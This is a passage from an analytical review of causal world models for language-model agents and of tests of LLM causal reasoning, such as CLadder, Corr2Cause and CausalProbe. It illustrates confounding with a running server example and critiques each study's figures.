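The agent could have avoided this by declaring that something unrecorded might affect both variables. An inference engine like the one Bareinboim describes would then report that the log doesn't determine the effect, and the agent could recognize that it needed traffic data or an experiment. But the language model has to suggest that possibility itself, because nothing in a two-column log points to it. *Causal MAS* (2025), a survey of systems that combine several language-model agents for causal analysis, lists hidden confounders and feedback loops among the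 problems such systems still need to handle. Feedback loops are common on real servers. If the scaling rule added workers because responses were slow, the number of workers and the response time would affect each other.

The two-variable model reproduces the log's rates exactly, so checking it against old records wouldn't reveal the mistake, but acting on it by turning the workers off would. About 60 of the next 100 responses would then be slow, and if the true rate were 42%, a count above 52 would be rare.

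The agent then has to revise its model. Suppose the log contains 1,000 requests with the workers off, and the agent adds the 100 new ones to it. Its estimate rises from 42% to 43.6%, still below 50%, so it leaves the workers off. It would need more than 800 new requests for the estimate to pass 50%. If it kept the results of its own actions separate from the log, it could replace 42% with 60% at once, turn the workers on and discover that the figure for that setting is 35%. It would then be right about both settings but still unable to predict the effect of a surge in traffic.

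Some designs automate this step. Aryan and Liu, in *Causal Reflection with Language Models*, describe a mechanism that generates new causal hypotheses when predictions and outcomes differ. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Aware Large Language Models*, use feedback from the environment to update a structural causal model, which they pass to a reinforcement-learning agent that plays Crafter, an open-world game.

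### A learned model that a language model consults

Gkountouras, Lindemann and colleagues (2024), in *Language Agents Meet Causality*, had software find the variables as well. Their system learns from pictures of an environment, each paired with a sentence about the action taken, such as "you moved the blue car". One environment is an eight-by-eight grid with vehicles, obstacles and traffic lights, and the other is a simulated kitchen. The causal model has four parts:

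- A network compresses each picture into a short list of numbers, in which facts about different objects are mixed together.
- A reversible network rearranges these into numbers that each follow one causal variable, such as the state of a traffic light.
- A transition model predicts how the rearranged numbers change after an action described in words.
- A mapper, trained on a small set of labelled pictures, attaches names to the numbers, and fixed rules turn the result into a sentence.

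The language model proposes an action, receives a description of the predicted next state, and can explore several sequences this way before it acts.

A network doesn't necessarily separate variables correctly, so Gkountouras and colleagues use an earlier method, BISCUIT, which guarantees correct separation if each variable responds to actions in its own pattern and the patterns vary over time. If one server command always both turned on workers and redirected visitors, the two effects could be impossible to separate. The method also needs a lot of data. With a million pictures of the grid, the learned variables accounted for 99% of the variation in the true ones, but with 15,000 they accounted for only 54–60%.

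The researchers compared this model's predictions with those of Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Llama's prompt described the environment and its rules and gave two relevant examples.

| Share of correct predictions | 1 action | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, causal model | 95% | 83% | 76% |
| Grid, language model | 39% | 9% | 0.5% |
| Kitchen, causal model | 82% | 63% | not tested |
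| Kitchen, language model | 48% | 11% | not tested |

The language model did better than the causal model on one type of action, picking up objects in the kitchen, with 69% correct compared with 43%. Gkountouras and colleagues think this is partly because the causal model treats an object's three coordinates as independent. They also report better planning with the causal model, especially over many steps.

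The paper describes the comparison as isolating the effect of causal understanding, but the causal model had trained on a large set of pictures from the same environment, while the language model had seen two examples. A better control would be an ordinary predictive network trained on the same pictures. Such a network might have done well, because the training data came from random actions. Random actions remove confounding, as the server's coin-toss experiment showed, so even a model with no causal graph can learn their effects.

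### World models written as programs

Some systems store the causal model as code, which people can read and correct. In WorldCoder, which Tang, Key and Ellis introduced in 2024, a language model writes Python functions that return the next state and the reward for any state and action. When the program's output doesn't match a recorded transition, the language model repairs the program. The planner only runs the code, so it makes no further calls to the language model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, contrasts WorldCoder with agents that use the language model to predict the result of each action.

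A single program becomes hard to write as the environment grows. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, have a language model write hundreds of small programs instead. For a video game, one program might state that the player dies on touching a skull, and another that pressing "left" on a platform gives a certain speed. The system combines their predictions in a weighted product:

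P(next state | history, action) ∝ ∏ Pᵢ(next state | history, action)^θᵢ

Here Pᵢ is the prediction of program i and θᵢ is its weight. Each program predicts definite values for some features of the next state. The system adds a little noise to these predictions and treats all values as equally likely for any feature the program doesn't mention.

On the server, one program could predict a fast response with 80% probability whenever workers are on, and another could predict a slow response with 80% probability whenever traffic is high. When both conditions hold, the two predictions cancel out if the programs have equal weights, giving a 50% chance of a slow response. Raising the traffic program's weight from 1 to 1.3 brings this to the true 60%. The system chooses the weights that make the recorded data most likely, deletes programs with very low weights, and repeats the process when new data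 arrive.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested PoE-World on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, starting from less than a minute of recorded play. In Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World's agent collected the first key and scored 100 points. WorldCoder's agent scored zero, as did a standard reinforcement-learning agent after 20 million steps. PoE-World's model of the game had over 4,000 lines of code, while WorldCoder's had under 100 and allowed the player to fly. In Pong, PoE-World's agent lost by about 12 points on average and WorldCoder's by 17, but the reinforcement-learning agent won by 17 after much longer training.

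The system also learns hard constraints that rule out physically impossible scenes. Without them, planning succeeded in two of nine attempts at Montezuma's Revenge instead of five, although accuracy at predicting the next frame barely changed (30% compared with 31%). Average prediction accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful a model is for planning.

Both systems use code, so these results are good evidence for many small programs over one large one, but weaker evidence for code in general. Piriyakulkij and colleagues point out that neural networks can be modular too. Their system also needs a separate program to detect objects on the screen, and they had to adapt that program by hand for each game.

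Writing a model as code doesn't make it causally correct. Given the log without traffic, a language model could write a program that makes the same mistake as the two-variable model, and the program would pass every check against the log. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that repeatedly writing, repairing and querying simulators written as code often takes substantial computation.

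### Causal scores for actions

*CausalPlan* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2025) leaves the planning to the language model and adjusts the probabilities of the actions it proposes. The paper uses Overcooked, a game in which two players cook onion soup together. In this game, small language models often propose impossible actions, such as putting an onion in the pot before picking one up.

The researchers first record games and train a network to estimate which features of the kitchen, and which previous actions, influence the next action. The result is a table of numbers between 0 and 1. In one kitchen, "pick up onion" has an influence of 0.6 on "put onion in pot", and "pot with two onions" has an influence of 0.9. An action's causal score is the sum of the influences from everything currently true. The system combines it with the language model's own probability for the action:

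adjusted value = γ × language model's probability + (1 − γ) × causal score

It then converts the values into probabilities with a softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them add up to one.

Suppose a player has just picked up an onion and the pot contains two. The language model assigns probability 0.3 to putting the onion in the pot and 0.7 to leaving it on the counter. The causal scores are 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 for the pot and 0.5 for the counter. With γ = 0.5, the adjusted values are 0.9 and 0.6, so the agent now chooses the pot 57% of the time. If none of the language model's proposals is a valid action, the system takes the action with the highest causal score.

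Average scores rose by 29% for Qwen-14B and 22% for Llama-70B. In one kitchen, the researchers also measured each component's contribution with Llama-8B:

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| One prompt | 110.7 |
| Separate prompts for analysis and planning | 121.3 |
| Two prompts and causal scores | 141.3 |
| Two prompts, causal scores and backup action | 150.7 |

Nguyen and colleagues state that scores were 27% higher than the two-prompt agent's, but by these figures the gain is 16%. The 27% is close to the gain over the one-prompt agent.

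A more serious problem is that the scores reflect how the recorded players behaved. The arrows in this graph run from the situation to the player's next action, not from an action to its consequences. If the graph were trained on the server's log, it would learn that high traffic leads to turning on workers, because the scaling rule turns them on when traffic is high. Its scores would still favor turning them on after a software release had made them harmful. The main experiments also don't compare these scores with a non-causal score, such as how often each action followed each situation in the recordings, so the improvement could come from imitating competent players.

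### Causal knowledge kept across tasks

Each of these models covers one environment. *CauProphet* (Wu and Lu, 2026) describes an agent of the same name that keeps causal knowledge for later tasks. Its long-term store contains a graph and written explanations, with the conditions and time scales under which each relationship should hold. For a new task, the language model retrieves what seems relevant, checks it against current evidence, and builds a temporary model of the situation. A separate program lists the combinations of hypotheses that could all be true together and suggests observations that would distinguish between those combinations.

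After a task, the language model can record a claim for or against a stored relationship, with low, medium or high confidence. The system calculates

L = h + Σ(supporting weights) − Σ(contradicting weights), p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

where h is 0.25, 0.75 or 1.25, depending on the confidence of the original hypothesis, and the weights for new claims are 0.5, 1 and 2. Suppose the agent starts with medium confidence that workers speed up responses, so h = 0.75 and p is 68%. A supporting claim with medium confidence raises p to 85%. A contradicting claim with high confidence then lowers it to 44%, and because L is now negative, the system stops following that arrow when it searches its graph.

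The formula assumes that the claims are independent given whether the relationship holds, and confounded evidence breaks this assumption. For example, an agent could read logs without traffic columns on three different tasks and record three medium-confidence claims that workers slow responses down. Starting from the weakest prior, it would reach 96% confidence, although all three logs omitted the same confounder, traffic.

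Wu and Lu compared CauProphet with other agents that used the same language model, including ReAct, a standard loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In one test, the agents wrote formulas to rank Chinese stocks by expected next-day return. CauProphet's rankings had an average correlation of 0.051 with the actual rankings, 25% higher than the 0.041 for ReAct with a text memory.

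Nearly all of that lead came from one half-year, late 2016, when the text-memory agent's formula had a correlation of −0.051 and CauProphet's had 0.083. Across the other five half-years of the price study, each agent's formulas averaged 0.072 or 0.073. In the study that used only trading volume, the text-memory agent did slightly better. CauProphet submitted the same formula in every period of the price study, so its success there didn't depend on revising its causal knowledge. It also used 1.8 to 1.9 times as many tokens (pieces of text the model reads or writes) as the text-memory agent.

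In another test, an agent with CauProphet's causal memory and an agent with text memory each had five rounds to improve formulas on the same historical data. The causal-memory agent submitted better formulas in later rounds, while the text-memory agent submitted the same one every time. But the causal-memory agent also tried 90 candidates, and the other tried 39. The causal notes may have encouraged the extra search, but a plain instruction to keep searching might have done so too.

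The best evidence comes from a game in which the agent designs drones to survive in a partly hidden environment. Wu and Lu removed components and ran each version three times in each of three scenarios.

| Agent | Average survival across scenarios |
|---|---|
| Full CauProphet | 66% |
| Without stored knowledge, task model and hypothesis comparison | 57% |
| Without any causal components or tools | 54% |
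| ReAct | 53% |

The pattern suggests that explicit hypotheses helped more than tools for causal calculation. However, the standard deviation between runs of the same version was as high as 15 percentage points. Wu and Lu also didn't test a version with equally detailed non-causal notes in place of the causal components, so the comparison doesn't show whether the benefit came from the causal content or from writing hypotheses down.

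The two kinds of knowledge may be hard to separate in real use. In Wu and Lu's case studies of a shopping decision and a classroom experiment, the agent saved new written explanations but left the relationships in its long-term graph unchanged.

### Comparing causal graphs with other aids

Song and Cai (2027; released in October 2026 ahead of a conference) make a broader comparison in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, using environments made of modules, such as a shop's payment and delivery services. Their system, CausalCompose, records each module's actions and looks for changes that follow in other modules. It then joins the modules' mechanisms into one model. Before each action, it can check that the necessary earlier steps have happened and predict the consequences.

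They prove that CausalCompose finds every true arrow if it gets enough trials. If q is the chance that the relevant action occurs in a trial and r the chance that the system detects the response, the probability of missing any of E true arrows after N trials is at most

E × e^(−Nqr)

With ten arrows, q = 0.5 and r = 0.8, 14 trials bring this below 4%. But the proof uses a rule that accepts an arrow after a single detected response, and the proof puts no limit on false arrows. If two unrelated modules happened to change together in 5% of trials, the rule would have a 51% chance of accepting a false arrow between them within 14 trials. The system also treats every action as an intervention, which can be a mistake, as with an agent that turns on workers only in high traffic.

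Song and Cai tested agents on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, and on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. These are some of the success rates:

| Information or system | Shop | Airline | Household |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 38.1% | 18.2% | 41.8% |
| Predictions from recorded sequences | 33.3% | 33.3% | 37.3% |
| Correlations | 43.9% | 21.9% | 35.1% |
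| True causal graph | 52.4% | 23.8% | 42.5% |
| CausalCompose | 54.9% | 39.1% | 49.6% |

CausalCompose beats its main baseline, the recorded-sequence model, by 22, 6 and 12 percentage points. But in the shop and the household, the agent does worse with that baseline than with no world model, so part of the margin there reflects harm from the baseline.

Comparing the rows for correlations and the true graph is a better test of causal content, because both describe relationships between parts of the environment but only the true graph describes them correctly. The true graph scores higher by about 8, 2 and 7 points. CausalCompose beats the true graph by 2, 15 and 7 points. No graph can be more accurate than the true one, so this advantage must come from something else, such as CausalCompose's checks before actions, its feedback afterwards or the wording of its prompts. Wording can have a large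 effect, as a closely related variant dropped from 39% to 28% on the airline tasks when its prompt lacked what Song and Cai call the "constraint verb".

Song and Cai found an even larger effect from highlighting the agent's current goal. Without any change to the graphs, this raised success on a set of τ-bench tasks from 45% to 75% for an agent with the true graph, and from 45% to 60% for an agent with a graph discovered from data. Before the highlighting, the two agents did equally well, so errors in the discovered graph weren't limiting them. Song and Cai don't report the effect of highlighting on an agent with no graph, so we can't tell whether it helped the agents use their graphs or just reminded them of the goal.

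On another set of tool-use tasks, API-Bank, success was 3.6% with recorded sequences, 4.6% with a discovered graph and 5.7% with the true graph. Causal theory predicts this order, but each step is a difference of only about one percentage point.

Extra calls to the language model don't explain the main results. CausalCompose made 16.8 calls per shop task, compared with 15.8 for the recorded-sequence baseline, and slightly fewer than the baseline on household tasks. But chance could explain some of the results. Many of the τ-bench baseline scores are exact multiples of 1/21, which suggests samples of 21 tasks, so one task would change a score by almost 5 points. Song and Cai describe results without confidence intervals as diagnostic comparisons, not precise rankings. They don't name the language model they used.

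Their simulation gives a much clearer result. They generated data in which a hidden variable affected both the agent's actions and the outcomes, then increased its strength from 0 to 1. The observational model's squared error rose from 0.043 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the true graph stayed near 0.040. The second model's advantage shrank by about half when the observed action revealed more about the hidden variable, which fits the role of traffic on the server.

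This agrees with a theorem in the same paper, which sets a minimum error for any predictor based only on observations. On the server with the workers kept on, such a predictor puts slow responses at 50% instead of 35%, so its squared error exceeds the best possible by (0.50 − 0.35)² = 0.0225, no matter how long the log is. But the experiment gave the causal model the correct graph, so it shows how much knowing the graph helps without testing how often an agent can obtain it.

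### Do coding agents need an executable model?

A capable agent might need less help. Rodionov (2026) tested this in July in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, using ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract games whose rules and goals the player must discover. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it takes compared with people playing for the first time.

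Rodionov built four versions of an agent based on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool:

- The textual version keeps a written description of the game's rules.
- The executable version also maintains a program that simulates the game.
- The simplification version also receives regular instructions to replace special cases with general rules.
- The verification version also receives templates and tools for checking that its program exactly reproduces every recorded screen.

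Every version could write and run temporary code, so the experiment tested what maintaining a simulator adds beyond temporary code. Each version played 25 public games once with each model and level of reasoning effort. The two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol came later and used updated software.

| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
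| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3 | not tested | not tested | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0 | not tested | not tested | 98.8 |

Requiring a simulator lowered the score in three of the four settings where Rodionov tested it. The verification version always scored highest, but used about two to three times as many price-weighted tokens as the textual version. Better models and more reasoning usually made a bigger difference than the choice of version. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol completed every level with only a written description, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

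The verification version's advantage can't be attributed to checking alone, because it also had simplification instructions, fixed templates and extra tools. The smaller margins could also be due to chance. With GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, the verification version scored 4.8 on one game where the textual version scored 90.6. If it had matched that score, its average over 25 games would have risen by 3.4 points, which is more than its lead over the textual version. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also both came out after the games became public, so they may have been trained on them.

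Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly in 2026. In March, when the test was new, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that frontier models scored under 1%. By July, Rodionov's best agent had scored 99 on the public games. But the public games are an easier demonstration set. The test's designers keep other games private to measure how well agents generalise, and Rodionov had no access to those.

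### Testing whether the causal content matters

One way to test whether a graph's causal content helps is to give some agents a wrong graph. In the server example, a tester could give one agent the true graph, another a graph with the arrow between traffic and workers reversed, and a third a text about servers that is the same length but makes no causal claims. All three would get the same log, reminders, tools and token budget. If the first two agents use their graphs, the one with the true graph should keep the workers on and get 35% slow responses, while the one with the reversed arrow should switch them off and get 60%. If they perform equally well, the graph is probably helping in some other way, perhaps by reminding the agent to consider traffic. Song and Cai's comparison of correlations with the true graph is the closest to this design among the studies above.

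How much a causal model helps also depends on whether the environment's data are confounded. When Song and Cai set the strength of the hidden variable to zero, the observational model's error (0.043) was almost the same as the causal model's (0.040). Likewise, if the server's scaling rule were a coin toss instead of a response to traffic, the correct 35% and 60% could be read directly from the log, and the two-variable model that failed earlier would be enough to get the right advice. Gkountouras and colleagues trained on random actions, and the agents in Rodionov's games chose their own actions and saw the results. Neither environment had anything like the server's scaling rule, so neither could show much of the benefit that a correct causal graph provides when the data are confounded.

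## What do written causal questions measure?

The easiest way to test an agent's causal model is to describe a system in words and ask about it. Suppose a tester gives an agent the server's seven probabilities, then asks how often responses will be slow if engineers switch the workers on for every request. The causal answer is 0.35, and an agent that answers 0.50 has used the correlation in the log.

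Other wrong answers suggest other mistakes. An agent might answer 0.60 because it confused "on" with "off", or because it considered only high traffic. An answer of 0.37 is probably an arithmetic slip.

Most published tests use yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, which are easier to mark but reveal less. "Would switching the workers on for every request make slow responses more common?" is still a useful question, because the right answer is "no" but an agent relying only on the correlation in the log would answer "yes". If the scaling rule switched the workers on at random, that agent would also answer "no", so a right answer would be no evidence of causal reasoning.

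### Naming the cause in a pair

The simplest tests require a language model to identify which of two named variables causes the other. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues drew attention to this approach in 2023. As *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) explains, a language model can answer from the variables' names or descriptions, whereas a statistical method uses their measured values.

A language model can often answer a written causal question from the variables' names alone. *LMPriors* (2022) used the Tübingen pairs, a standard collection of real variables with a known or presumed causal direction. A language model that read only descriptions of the variables got 83.5% of the directions right, while a statistical method that used only the measurements got 58.7%.

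Such a test measures what a model knows about the world. Zečević and colleagues point out that high accuracy on these pairs doesn't show that a model can infer causes, and that the collection's curators don't guarantee that all the official answers are correct. An agent that knows how servers usually work would say that traffic drives the workers, but that would be wrong for the second server, where workers attract traffic.

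### Calculating from a stated model

CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, removes the need for such knowledge. A program chooses a causal graph, a set of probabilities, a story that names the variables, and one of ten question types. It computes the answer from the formal model and fills in a text template. The question types cover all three rungs of Pearl's ladder. Some stories contradict common sense and others use invented words (*CRAwDAD*, 2025), so a language model can't rely on familiar facts.

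*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 got 52% right and GPT-4 got 62% in the original tests. Guessing gives about 50%. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new questions with the same program and tested newer models. They also trained a random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, on superficial features such as a question's length, some of its numbers and whether it contained words like "increase".

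| Share correct | All questions | Average effect | Deterministic counterfactual | Collider bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 87% | 97% | 49% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 99% | 67% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5, immediate answer | 81% | 96% | 70% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 95% | 99.6% | 94% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 94% | 99% | 93% | 70% |

### Inferring causes from correlations

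*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests causal reasoning when the graph is unknown, whereas CLadder states the graph. Each question in its test, Corr2Cause, lists which variables correlate and which are independent, then proposes a causal claim. The claim is valid only if it holds in every causal graph that fits the list, assuming no hidden variables and no effects that exactly cancel.

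On the original server, traffic, workers and slow responses all correlate with one another, and each correlation remains when the third variable is held fixed. Six causal graphs fit this pattern, so "traffic directly causes slow responses" is not a valid conclusion, although it is true. If a coin toss set the workers, they would be independent of traffic, while both would still correlate with slow responses. Only one graph fits that pattern, with arrows from traffic and from workers to slow responses, so the same conclusion would be valid.

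The variables have names such as A and B, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. GPT-4's F1 score of 0.29, mentioned earlier, is from 2023, and random guessing gets 0.20. GPT-4's accuracy was 65%, but always answering "invalid" would have got 85%, because most of the claims were invalid.

Training on Corr2Cause raised the best model's F1 to 0.95. Rephrasing the claims lowered it to 0.55, and renaming the variables with letters from the other end of the alphabet lowered it to 0.68. The model had learned a procedure that depended partly on the wording. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) improved the results of five models without training them, by asking for one step of a standard causal-discovery algorithm at a time. Those results held up under renaming and paraphrasing.

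### New text and hidden values

A model may also have seen a test's questions, or the text behind them, during training. Chi, Li and colleagues (*Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2025) built CausalProbe-2024 from news published after the four tested models' training data ended. They also checked statistically for signs that a model had trained on a given text. All four models did worse on CausalProbe-2024 than on older causal tests, and the best, Claude 3 Opus, scored below 70% on the hard version.

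Chi and colleagues conclude that the models mostly recalled causal knowledge, but the new test differed from the old ones in other ways besides being more recent. Its hard version, for example, deliberately included misleading causal claims. Comparing old and new questions of the same type would be more informative. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues did this and found no difference, though their models were close to chance on both. Newer models may also have trained on news from 2024, so questions based on that news may not rule out recall for them.

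In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) isolate a different skill, abduction, which means working out hidden values. They argue that many "counterfactual" questions state every relevant value, so a model can answer them without abduction by changing one value and recalculating. Their questions use short computer programs with a hidden number r.

In one program, r is a whole number from 2 to 8. If the input x is 15 or less, the program returns r − x. If x is above 15, it returns x + r when r is below 5, and r × x otherwise. Suppose it ran with x = 10 and returned −5. What would it have returned with x = 20? Since r − 10 = −5, r was 5, so the answer is 5 × 20 = 100. An easier, interventional version gives r and requires only the result for x = 20.

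The accuracy of strong 2025 models, including o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, fell by 25–40% from the easier version to the harder one. The researchers found that models consistently failed at abduction. The extra step also gives a model another chance to make a mistake. Some programs allow several values of r, so a model must find every possible answer.

### Right answers without causal reasoning

A right answer may come from a memorised fact, from familiar names or from a pattern in how the questions were written. Stories that contradict common sense control for memorised facts, and invented words control for familiar names. In tests by Clarke and colleagues, GPT-5.5 with reasoning passed both controls, scoring 94% on CLadder's ordinary stories, 95% on those that contradict common sense and 94% on those with invented words.

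A model can't have memorised the answers to newly generated questions, but it may have memorised their templates. CLadder has been public since 2023, and Clarke and colleagues think models have probably learned its patterns. A model can almost always answer its questions about average effects correctly by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease. For collider bias, the answer depends only on whether the question asks if one variable affects another or if it does not. Training on 16,000 public examples raised the scores of four small models from 52–64% to above 94%.

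Clarke and colleagues also removed information from the questions. Removing the background conditions and the causal graph lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When the researchers removed probabilities that the calculation needs, the models still got 61–71% right, although they should have had to guess.

This shows that the test has shortcuts, but it is weaker evidence that the models depend on them, because a model may guess when information is missing and still calculate the answer when it is present. About a quarter of the questions ask only for observational probabilities, which don't require the graph.

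The scores for individual question types also fit the explanation poorly. Collider questions have the simplest pattern, yet GPT-5.2 with reasoning got only 59% of them right and GPT-5.6 Sol got 70%. The random forest was at chance on deterministic counterfactuals, while GPT-5.5 scored 94%. Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.5's overall score from 81% to 95%, although memorised patterns should have helped its immediate answers too.

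Better questions could test whether an agent uses the graph. For example, a tester could describe each of the two servers with identical logs and ask whether keeping the workers on would make slow responses less common. The answer is "yes" for the first server and "no" for the second. An agent that ignores the graph will give the same answer for both, so it can't get more than half of the questions in such pairs right.

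### Changing the variables' names

In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced the variable names in existing questions with symbols such as X₁. On CLadder's interventional questions, the average accuracy of five small models fell from 62% to 54%, and the average for nine larger open-weight models fell from 64% to 58%. Accuracy fell more on stories about topics the models know well, by as much as 21 points for vaccines.

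But some of the renamed questions no longer make sense, so a model that reasoned perfectly could get them wrong. "Will drinking coffee increase the chance of ringing alarm?" became "Will X₂ coffee increase the chance of ringing X₁?", while the rest of the question still referred to people who "drink coffee". In another example, freckles were X₃ in the data but X₂ in the question, although X₂ had already been used for the treatment.

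Yu and Zhou argue that bad grammar wasn't the main cause, because renaming made no difference to questions that already used invented words. But the models were already close to chance on those questions, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The researchers also replaced every noun in two tests of everyday causal knowledge, and the larger models' accuracy fell from 92% to 62% on one of them. It is hard to count that drop against the models, because the nouns contain the information these questions are about.

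*Vernier* (Yu, 2026) examined what happens inside the network. Renaming may remove information the network needs, or the network may still have the information but fail to use it. Yu trained small open models on the original and renamed versions of 1,500 CLadder questions together, then tested them on 200 others.

| Model | Original names | Renamed | Original names, after training | Renamed, after training |
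|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5% | 54.5% | 86.8% | 89.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.5% | 58.0% | 95.5% | 95.0% |

Yu also trained a probe to identify a question's story from the network's hidden state, its internal activity just before it answers. Yu trained the probe on original questions and then applied it to renamed ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe was right 48% of the time before the network's extra training and 69.5% afterwards. Information about the story had become easier to recover, so the network hadn't closed the gap by discarding that information.

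Yu also used activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a network into another. Before any extra training of the model, Yu copied the hidden state for an original question into the run for its renamed version, about four-fifths of the way through the network. The model then gave the renamed question the same answer as the original 97% of the time, compared with 68.5% when the copied state came from an unrelated question.

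Yu concludes that the network usually keeps the relevant information but reads it out differently when the names change. The patching result fits this, but the hidden state may already contain the chosen answer by that depth, and copying it would then transfer only the answer, without any reasoning. The probe detects which story a question uses, not which variable causes which, and it may rely on words that renaming leaves in place, such as "ringing" in the alarm story.

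The high scores after training are also ambiguous, because training on CLadder teaches the models its templates. The models had not trained on the everyday tests, and on one of these the gap between Qwen2.5-7B's scores on original and renamed questions shrank only from 34 to 25 points. The method failed on some of the models Yu tested, none of which had more than 32 billion parameters.

### Wrong answers despite causal knowledge

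Low scores can be as misleading as high ones, because a model can miss a causal question through an arithmetic mistake. One CLadder question gives the chance that a husband sets an alarm (77%) and the chance that it rings if he does (76%) or doesn't (26%), then asks whether ringing is less likely than silence. Answering takes only arithmetic, with no causal reasoning: 0.77 × 0.76 + 0.23 × 0.26 = 0.645, so ringing is more likely. GPT-5.2 got 75% of such questions right when it answered immediately and 99% when it reasoned first, so most of its errors when answering immediately were probably calculation mistakes.

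Immediate answers can also be very sensitive to wording. Clarke and colleagues found a question that GPT-5.2 always answered correctly until they deleted "hard" from "hard-working", after which the model was almost always wrong. On a nearly identical question with different variables, it was right 8% of the time.

The instructions can cause errors too. When Yu and Zhou asked five small models to work through a four-step causal analysis, the models gave no readable yes-or-no answer in 15–70% of cases. Average accuracy fell to 31%, well below chance. Some networks also answer wrongly even though they encode the correct causal direction internally.

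Ambiguous questions are harder to detect. "How often are responses slow if the workers are on?" could be a question about the log, which makes 0.50 correct. "How often would responses be slow if we switched the workers on?" could refer only to requests that now run without workers, which makes 0.20 correct. A tester should add "for every request, regardless of traffic" to the question before marking either answer wrong.

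These problems make one of Clarke and colleagues' results difficult to interpret. On CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions with abstract names, eleven models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol all scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, while the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79%. The models may be unable to answer such questions. But models of such different ability would also score about 50% if they gave the same answer to nearly every question, or if they all read the wording differently from its authors.

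### Checking answers against each other

A tester can learn more by asking several related questions and comparing the answers. Here are six about the server, whose workers are on for half of all requests.

| Question: what share of responses are, or would be, slow? | Causal answer | Answer from the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that ran with workers on | 50% | 50% |
| Requests that ran with workers off | 42% | 42% |
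| All requests, if we switched the workers on | 35% | 50% |
| All requests, if we switched the workers off | 60% | 42% |
| Requests that ran with workers off, if they had been on | 20% | 50% |
| Requests that ran with workers on, if they had been off | 78% | 42% |

Switching the workers on changes nothing for requests that already had them. The third answer must therefore be an average of the first and the fifth, weighted by how common each group is:

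0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 20% = 35%

Similarly, the fourth must be an average of the second and the sixth. An agent that answers 35% to the third question and 50% to the fifth contradicts itself. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) proposes a related check called double counterfactual consistency, in which undoing a hypothetical change should bring back the original answer.

The answers in the right-hand column also satisfy both equations, because they describe a server on which nothing confounds workers and responses. To detect an agent that gives these answers, the tester also has to ask about each level of traffic. If the agent says that workers reduce slow responses at both levels and don't affect traffic, it contradicts itself by also saying that switching them on makes slow responses more common overall.

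González and Nori (2024), in *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, base a test on two quantities that summarise many answers. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that an effect would not have happened without its cause, among cases where both occurred. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that the cause would have produced the effect, among cases where neither occurred. Writing x and y for the cause and effect, and x′ and y′ for their absence, the formulas are:

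PN = (P(y) − P(y | do(x′))) / P(x, y)

PS = (P(y | do(x)) − P(y)) / P(x′, y′)

For the server in high traffic, the cause is "workers off" and the effect is "slow response". PN is (0.66 − 0.60) / 0.18, or 1/3, which matches the earlier result that a slow response had a 2/3 chance of being slow even if the workers had been on. PS is (0.90 − 0.66) / 0.32, or 3/4. Both formulas assume that switching the workers on never makes a fast response slow. If the new workers run on separate machines with their own noise, this assumption fails and the true PN is 0.4.

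González and Nori tested models on arithmetic, where the true probabilities of necessity (PN) and sufficiency (PS) are known. One task used the numbers from 1 to 400, with divisibility by 3 as the cause and divisibility by 6 as the effect. PN is 1, because no number is divisible by 6 without being divisible by 3. PS is about 0.50, because 134 of the 267 numbers not divisible by 3 are even and would be divisible by 6 if they were also divisible by 3.

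The researchers asked each model about every number, first as it is and then supposing that it were divisible by 3, and calculated PN and PS from the answers. GPT-4's answers gave a PN of 0.984 and a PS of 0.505. In a smaller test with the numbers from 1 to 50, GPT-3.5 answered the direct questions nearly perfectly but got more than 25% of the hypothetical ones wrong.

The method separates knowing a fact from knowing what it depends on, but errors can cancel out in the totals. If a model wrongly said "yes" for ten odd numbers and "no" for ten even ones, its PS would still be correct, so a tester should also count individual errors. The premise that 10 is divisible by 3 is also impossible, so a model that rejects it may still understand divisibility.

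### What a high score supports

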